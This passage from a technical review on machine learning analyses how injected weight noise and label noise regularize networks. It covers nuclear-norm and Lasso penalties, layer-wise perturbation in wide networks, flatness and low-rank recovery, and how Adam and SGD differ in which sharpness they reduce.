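Each of the three noise terms averages to zero, and so does the product of any two different ones. Only their squares remain, so the smoothed loss is exactly

F + (s²/2n)(‖A‖²‖W₂‖² + q‖W₁Aᵀ‖²) + (s⁴/2n)·mq‖A‖².

The last term does not depend on the weights. The middle term is the penalty on the two factors.

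Many pairs of factors give the same product M = W₂W₁, and the minimizer uses the pair with the smallest penalty. Two inequalities show how small it can be. The average of two squares is at least the product of the two numbers, so the penalty is at least (s²/n)√q‖A‖·‖W₂‖·‖W₁Aᵀ‖. The product of the Frobenius norms of two matrices is in turn at least the nuclear norm of their product. The penalty is therefore at least

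(s²/n)·√q‖A‖ · (nuclear norm of MAᵀ).

Equality holds when W₂ and W₁Aᵀ share the singular values of MAᵀ evenly, up to a constant scale, which requires at least as many hidden units as the rank of MAᵀ. Minimizing over the factors leaves a least-squares problem with a nuclear-norm penalty on the matrix of predictions. Its solution soft-thresholds the singular values of the ordinary least-squares predictions at s²√q‖A‖. For a fully observed q×p matrix, ‖A‖ is √p, so the threshold is s²√(pq).

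Unlike the threshold for XXᵀ, this threshold does not depend on the number of columns, because E₂E₁ averages to zero for any number of hidden units. With p = q = 30 and s = 0.1, the threshold is 0.3 for both 30 and 300 hidden units.

To remove the observational noise, the threshold has to match the largest singular value of the error matrix, about (√p + √q)σ for independent errors. This gives

s² = σ(1/√p + 1/√q).

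For a 100×100 matrix with σ = 0.01, s² is 0.002 and the threshold is 0.2. The 2022 simulations with rectangular matrices used a threshold that was only about 30 percent of the corresponding noise edge.

### Squared parameters and the Lasso

The sparse regression model with coefficients β = w₊² − w₋², squared entry by entry, allows a similar calculation. Perturbing the parameters adds s² on average to every entry of w₊² and of w₋². The two additions cancel, so the average prediction stays the same, but the predictions now vary. Their variance raises the average loss by

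2s² Σⱼ cⱼ(w₊ⱼ² + w₋ⱼ²) + 2s⁴ Σⱼ cⱼ,

where cⱼ is the mean square of feature j. The second sum is a constant. For a given βⱼ, the quantity w₊ⱼ² + w₋ⱼ² is smallest when one of the two parameters is zero, and it then equals |βⱼ|. Minimizing the smoothed loss is therefore the same as minimizing

(1/2n)‖y − Aβ‖² + 2s² Σⱼ cⱼ|βⱼ|,

which is the Lasso. Orvieto and colleagues derive it for models that can fit the data exactly, but because the noise terms cancel, the result holds without that assumption.

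The strength of the injected noise, s, can be chosen using the standard theory of the Lasso. For features of unit variance, the penalty coefficient should be about σ√(2·ln p/n), roughly the largest correlation that pure noise produces with any of the p features. Setting 2s² equal to this gives s² = σ√(ln p/(2n)). With 1,000 features, 200 data points and σ = 0.1, s is about 0.11.

### When the small-noise formula is accurate

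For most models the smoothed loss has no closed form, and the trace-of-Hessian expansion takes its place. Orvieto and colleagues keep only the part of it that measures how strongly the predictions respond to the parameters. For the squared loss, this penalty is

(s²/2n) Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ(w)‖²,

where fᵢ is the prediction for example i. They prove that dropping the part that depends on the residuals is harmless in two situations.

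In the first case, the second derivatives of each prediction with respect to each parameter sum to zero. Linear networks satisfy this because their output is linear in any single weight. ReLU networks satisfy it wherever no unit is exactly at its kink. The formula then differs from the true smoothed loss by a term of order s³, while the penalty is of order s².

In the second, the model is rich enough to reach the minimum of a strongly convex loss, so the residuals go to zero as s does. The squared distance between the predictions at the minimizer of the true smoothed loss and those at the minimizer of the formula is then of order s³. The theorem compares predictions rather than parameters because many parameter vectors give the same predictions.

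XXᵀ fitted to noisy data satisfies neither condition, which is why the residual part supplied about half of its threshold.

Both theorems also assume a fixed number of parameters as s goes to zero. A network with thousands of units per layer and a fixed s can be far outside that regime.

### Why noise in every weight fails in wide networks

The constant (s⁴/2n)·mq‖A‖² in the linear network comes from E₂E₁Aᵀ, the part of the output that is pure noise in both layers. It is proportional to s⁴, so it looks negligible next to the penalty. But it also grows with the width m, because each hidden unit sends its own random contribution to the output, while the penalty does not grow. For inputs with uncorrelated features of unit variance, the constant overtakes the penalty at about

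m = 2μ/(s²√(pq))

hidden units, where μ is the nuclear norm of M. With ten inputs, one output, s = 0.1 and μ = 1, this is about 63. The constant is 0.025 for 50 hidden units, 0.15 for 300 and 2.5 for 5,000, compared with a penalty of about 0.03.

A constant does not move the minimizer, but the random gradients contain the same noise, and this causes the harm. In the ten-input example, the part of the gradient that consists only of injected noise has an average squared length of about 0.06 for 50 hidden units, 1.8 for 300 and 500 for 5,000, growing with the square of the width. A step size that works for a narrow network therefore lets the noise overwhelm the signal in a wide one.

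With three or more weight matrices, the extra terms do change the minimizer. One of them comes from noise in the second and third matrices together, and it adds

(s⁴/2n)·qm‖W₁Aᵀ‖²

to the loss, where m is the width of the layer between them. This pulls W₁ towards zero with a force proportional to the width. For an L-layer network, the term with noise in every layer is proportional to s to the power 2L times the product of all the widths. Orvieto and colleagues show that ReLU networks have the same problem.

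### Perturbing one layer at a time

The remedy is to pick one of the L layers at random at each step and perturb only that layer, with noise of variance Ls² instead of s². Each layer receives noise in a fraction 1/L of the steps, and the larger variance makes up for this exactly, so the terms with noise in a single layer keep their strength. Terms with noise in two or more layers never arise, because no step perturbs two layers. For a linear network the smoothed loss is then exactly

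F + (s²/2n) Σⱼ ‖W_L⋯Wⱼ₊₁‖² · ‖Wⱼ₋₁⋯W₁Aᵀ‖².

With two layers, this penalty leads to the nuclear norm. It stays bounded as the width grows, provided the initial weights shrink with the width in the usual way.

The gradients still become noisier as networks get wider. In the two-layer linear case, the squared length of their random part grows in proportion to the width rather than its square, so very wide networks may need smaller steps.

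For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, f(a) = Σⱼ vⱼ·max(bⱼ·a, 0), the penalty has two parts per hidden unit. One is the unit's mean squared output, and the other is vⱼ² times the mean squared length of the inputs that activate it. Multiplying bⱼ by a positive number and dividing vⱼ by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so the minimizer again makes the two parts equal. The penalty then becomes a sum over units of terms proportional to |vⱼ| rather than vⱼ². As in the Lasso, this penalty can remove units entirely by setting their vⱼ to zero.

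### Experiments with neural networks

Orvieto and colleagues first tested the linear network on 40 data points with ten features, of which only two mattered. With 50 hidden units, gradient descent reached the minimum of the regularized loss with either kind of noise, but with 300, only layer-wise noise came close.

They then trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on 1,024 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and tested them on 10,000 more. With 1,000 units per layer, both kinds of noise lowered the Hessian trace and raised test accuracy, and layer-wise noise did better. With 5,000 units, layer-wise noise still helped, but noise in all layers at once hindered convergence. The difference was smaller in convolutional networks, because they have far fewer channels than these networks have units.

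The most realistic test was ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where the SGD baseline reached about 94.4 percent accuracy. Layer-wise noise added 0.3 percentage points, averaged over three runs, at strengths where noise in all layers at once lowered accuracy. The gain is modest, and none of these data sets contained deliberately wrong labels, so the experiments support the analysis of width better than they support any claim about overfitting to errors in the data.

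Later evidence is less favourable for ordinary accuracy. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with random noise in the weights. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter so that growing the weights would not reduce the noise's relative size. They measured accuracy with and without random errors in the weights at test time. Such errors are a concern for analog chips that store weights as physical conductances.

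| Training noise | Accuracy (%), no weight errors | Weight errors of 0.03 | Weight errors of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3 | 72.0 | 47.1 |
| 0.03 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 52.6 |
| 0.05 | 78.7 | 76.3 | 56.6 |
| 0.08 | 77.1 | 75.2 | 61.4 |

Injected noise never improved accuracy when the weights had no errors, while SAM raised it to 81.2 percent. But noise made the network much more resistant to weight errors, and the smoothed loss measures this resistance directly.

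At every level of weight error, the best training noise was stronger than the error. Jacobson and colleagues explain this with a two-term PAC-Bayes bound. Stronger training noise raises one term, the training loss, but lowers the other, which depends on the squared size of the weights divided by the noise variance.

Under plain SGD, accuracy with weight errors peaked before the end of training and then declined. With strong training noise, it rose until training converged and then stayed level. At weight errors of 0.07, raising the noise gradually from zero gave 65.3 percent accuracy, compared with 61.4 percent for a constant level. In a simulation of a memory chip with large errors, the gradual schedule reached 74.3 percent, compared with 65.6 percent for plain SGD. On a chip with small errors, it was slightly less accurate than plain SGD.

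### When flatness means low rank

At an exact fit, the penalty from weak noise is s²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, so the noise selects the flattest fit. Whether this fit has low rank depends on the measurements.

Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues showed that when the fitted matrix M is a product of two factors, the flattest exact fits minimize the nuclear norm of D₁MD₂, where D₁ and D₂ are computed from the measurements. D₁ gives more weight to rows that enter the measurements more heavily, and D₂ does the same for columns, so the flattest fit can differ from the fit that minimizes the nuclear norm of M itself.

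Under the restricted isometry property, D₁ and D₂ are both close to the identity, so the two fits are nearly the same size. The proof that the flattest fit equals the true matrix, given enough random measurements, relies on this.

Matrix completion lacks the property, because a low-rank matrix can have most of its weight in unobserved entries. Here D₁ depends on how many entries of each row are observed. Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues prove only approximate recovery, and their proof needs more data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it requires a fraction √(r/d) of the entries of a d×d matrix of rank r, compared with r/d for nuclear-norm minimization. For r = 4 and d = 10,000, these are 2 percent and 0.04 percent. In their simulations, the flattest fits recovered the matrix exactly from fewer entries than the theorem requires.

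*The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* extends the result to products of any number L of matrices. If the measurements preserve the norm of rank-one matrices up to a relative error δ, the smallest possible trace among networks with product M is

L·(d₀d_L)^(1/L) · (nuclear norm of M)^(2−2/L),

up to a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, where d₀ and d_L are the input and output dimensions. The flattest exact fit therefore has a nuclear norm at most (1+δ)/(1−δ) times the smallest possible. For δ = 0.1, that is 22 percent above the minimum. The paper proves approximate recovery, with an error that shrinks as the number of measurements n grows. By comparison, the exact fit with the smallest Frobenius norm has an expected squared error of 1 − n/(d₀d_L) times the squared norm of the true matrix. For a 100×100 matrix and 2,500 measurements, it misses 75 percent.

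The result depends on letting every entry of the weight matrices vary. If the matrices must be diagonal, the flattest fits minimize the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power 2 − 2/L. For large L this approaches the sum of squares, which does not favour low rank. When all entries can vary, the off-diagonal weights are still zero at the solution, but perturbing them changes the output, and their contribution to the trace restores the preference for low rank.

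### Flat networks that memorize

Good solutions can be sharp, as Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 by rescaling networks. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 changes no prediction but can make the minimum much sharper. This is consistent with the recovery results, which show only that the flattest fits are good.

The more serious question is whether the flattest fits always generalize well. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) answers it for two-layer ReLU networks on a simple task, in which each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two.

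If the hidden units have no bias (a constant added to the input of each unit), every flattest exact fit generalizes once the number of examples is somewhat larger than d. With a bias, some flattest fits merely memorize. The reason is a lower bound on the trace. At an exact fit to labels of ±1, each example contributes at least 2√(d+1) to the sum of squared prediction gradients, so for the mean squared error the trace is at least 4√(d+1), or about 22 for d = 30. Two very different networks reach this bound:

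- A network with four active units that use only the first two inputs and give the correct label for every possible input.
- A network with one unit per training example. The bias lets each unit respond to its own example and to nothing else, so the network outputs zero for every other input.

With 100 training examples and d = 30, the second network fails on almost all of the roughly one billion possible inputs. Its first-layer weights point in up to 30 different directions, while those of the first network span only two. Flatness therefore does not guarantee generalization or low rank here. Without a bias, a unit responds to about half of all inputs, so it cannot respond to only one example.

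Wen and colleagues also trained such networks with SAM on one example at a time, which lowers the trace much as label noise does. They tried two other architectures, one with simplified batch normalization, which divides each hidden unit's output by its typical size over the training set. The other used simplified layer normalization, which divides all the hidden outputs for one example by the length of the vector they form.

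| Architecture | Do all flattest fits generalize? | Did SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

With a bias, SAM found a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test accuracy was far lower and began to fall after 4,000 passes through the data. With batch normalization, flatness did lead to a simple solution. The first-layer weights on the two relevant inputs had norms of about 42.5, while those on every other input had norms of at most 5.7. The last row of the table shows that SAM can also find good solutions for reasons other than flatness, but nobody has identified those reasons.

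The experiments did not include random weight noise. But when that noise is weak, its penalty is the same trace, so the penalty cannot distinguish the memorizing network from the simple one either.

Larger networks give no clearer support. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) studied mostly transformers and found that sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with test error. In several cases, sharper minima did better on data that differed from the training data.

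### Adam and a different kind of sharpness

The results on label noise assume SGD, but most large networks are trained with Adam. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* shows that, with label noise, Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, whereas SGD lowers the sum of the entries themselves.

Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Near an exact fit, label noise makes this average proportional to Hⱼⱼ, the curvature along parameter j. The drift along the set of exact fits therefore reduces each Hⱼⱼ with weight 1/√Hⱼⱼ, which is equivalent to reducing Σⱼ√Hⱼⱼ.

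In the sparse regression model, Hⱼⱼ is proportional to the square of a parameter, so its square root is proportional to √|βⱼ|. SGD with label noise minimizes the sum of |βⱼ| among exact fits, and Adam minimizes the sum of √|βⱼ|. The absolute values of the coefficient vectors (1, 1) and (2, 0) both sum to 2, but their square roots sum to 2 and 1.41, so Adam favors the sparse vector. In an experiment with 10,000 features and 50 nonzero coefficients, Adam's test loss dropped abruptly to near zero at about 420 examples, while SGD's fell gradually as the number of examples grew.

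For low-rank targets, the ranking of Adam and SGD reverses. In matrix sensing with two and with five factors, Adam ended with a smaller sum of roots than SGD but a larger Hessian trace and higher test error. The paper suggests that Adam's measure does not favour low rank.

A calculation for two factors and Gaussian measurements suggests another possible cause. In that setting, the sum of roots is approximately proportional to the total length of the weight vectors entering and leaving the hidden units. For square matrices, the smallest sum of roots for a given product is proportional to the sum of the square roots of its singular values, which favours low rank even more strongly than the nuclear norm does. But the sum of roots also depends on how the product is spread over the hidden units, and the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, so Adam may stop at a poor one with many hidden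 units still in use.

The theory applies only near a set of exact fits, with a running average that changes very slowly, and it does not cover weight decay. For matrix recovery, it favors SGD when the regularization comes from label noise. The optimizer matters less when the noise is added to the iterate, because the smoothed loss is the same whichever optimizer minimizes it. With small enough steps, Adam and SGD should both settle at stationary points of that loss.
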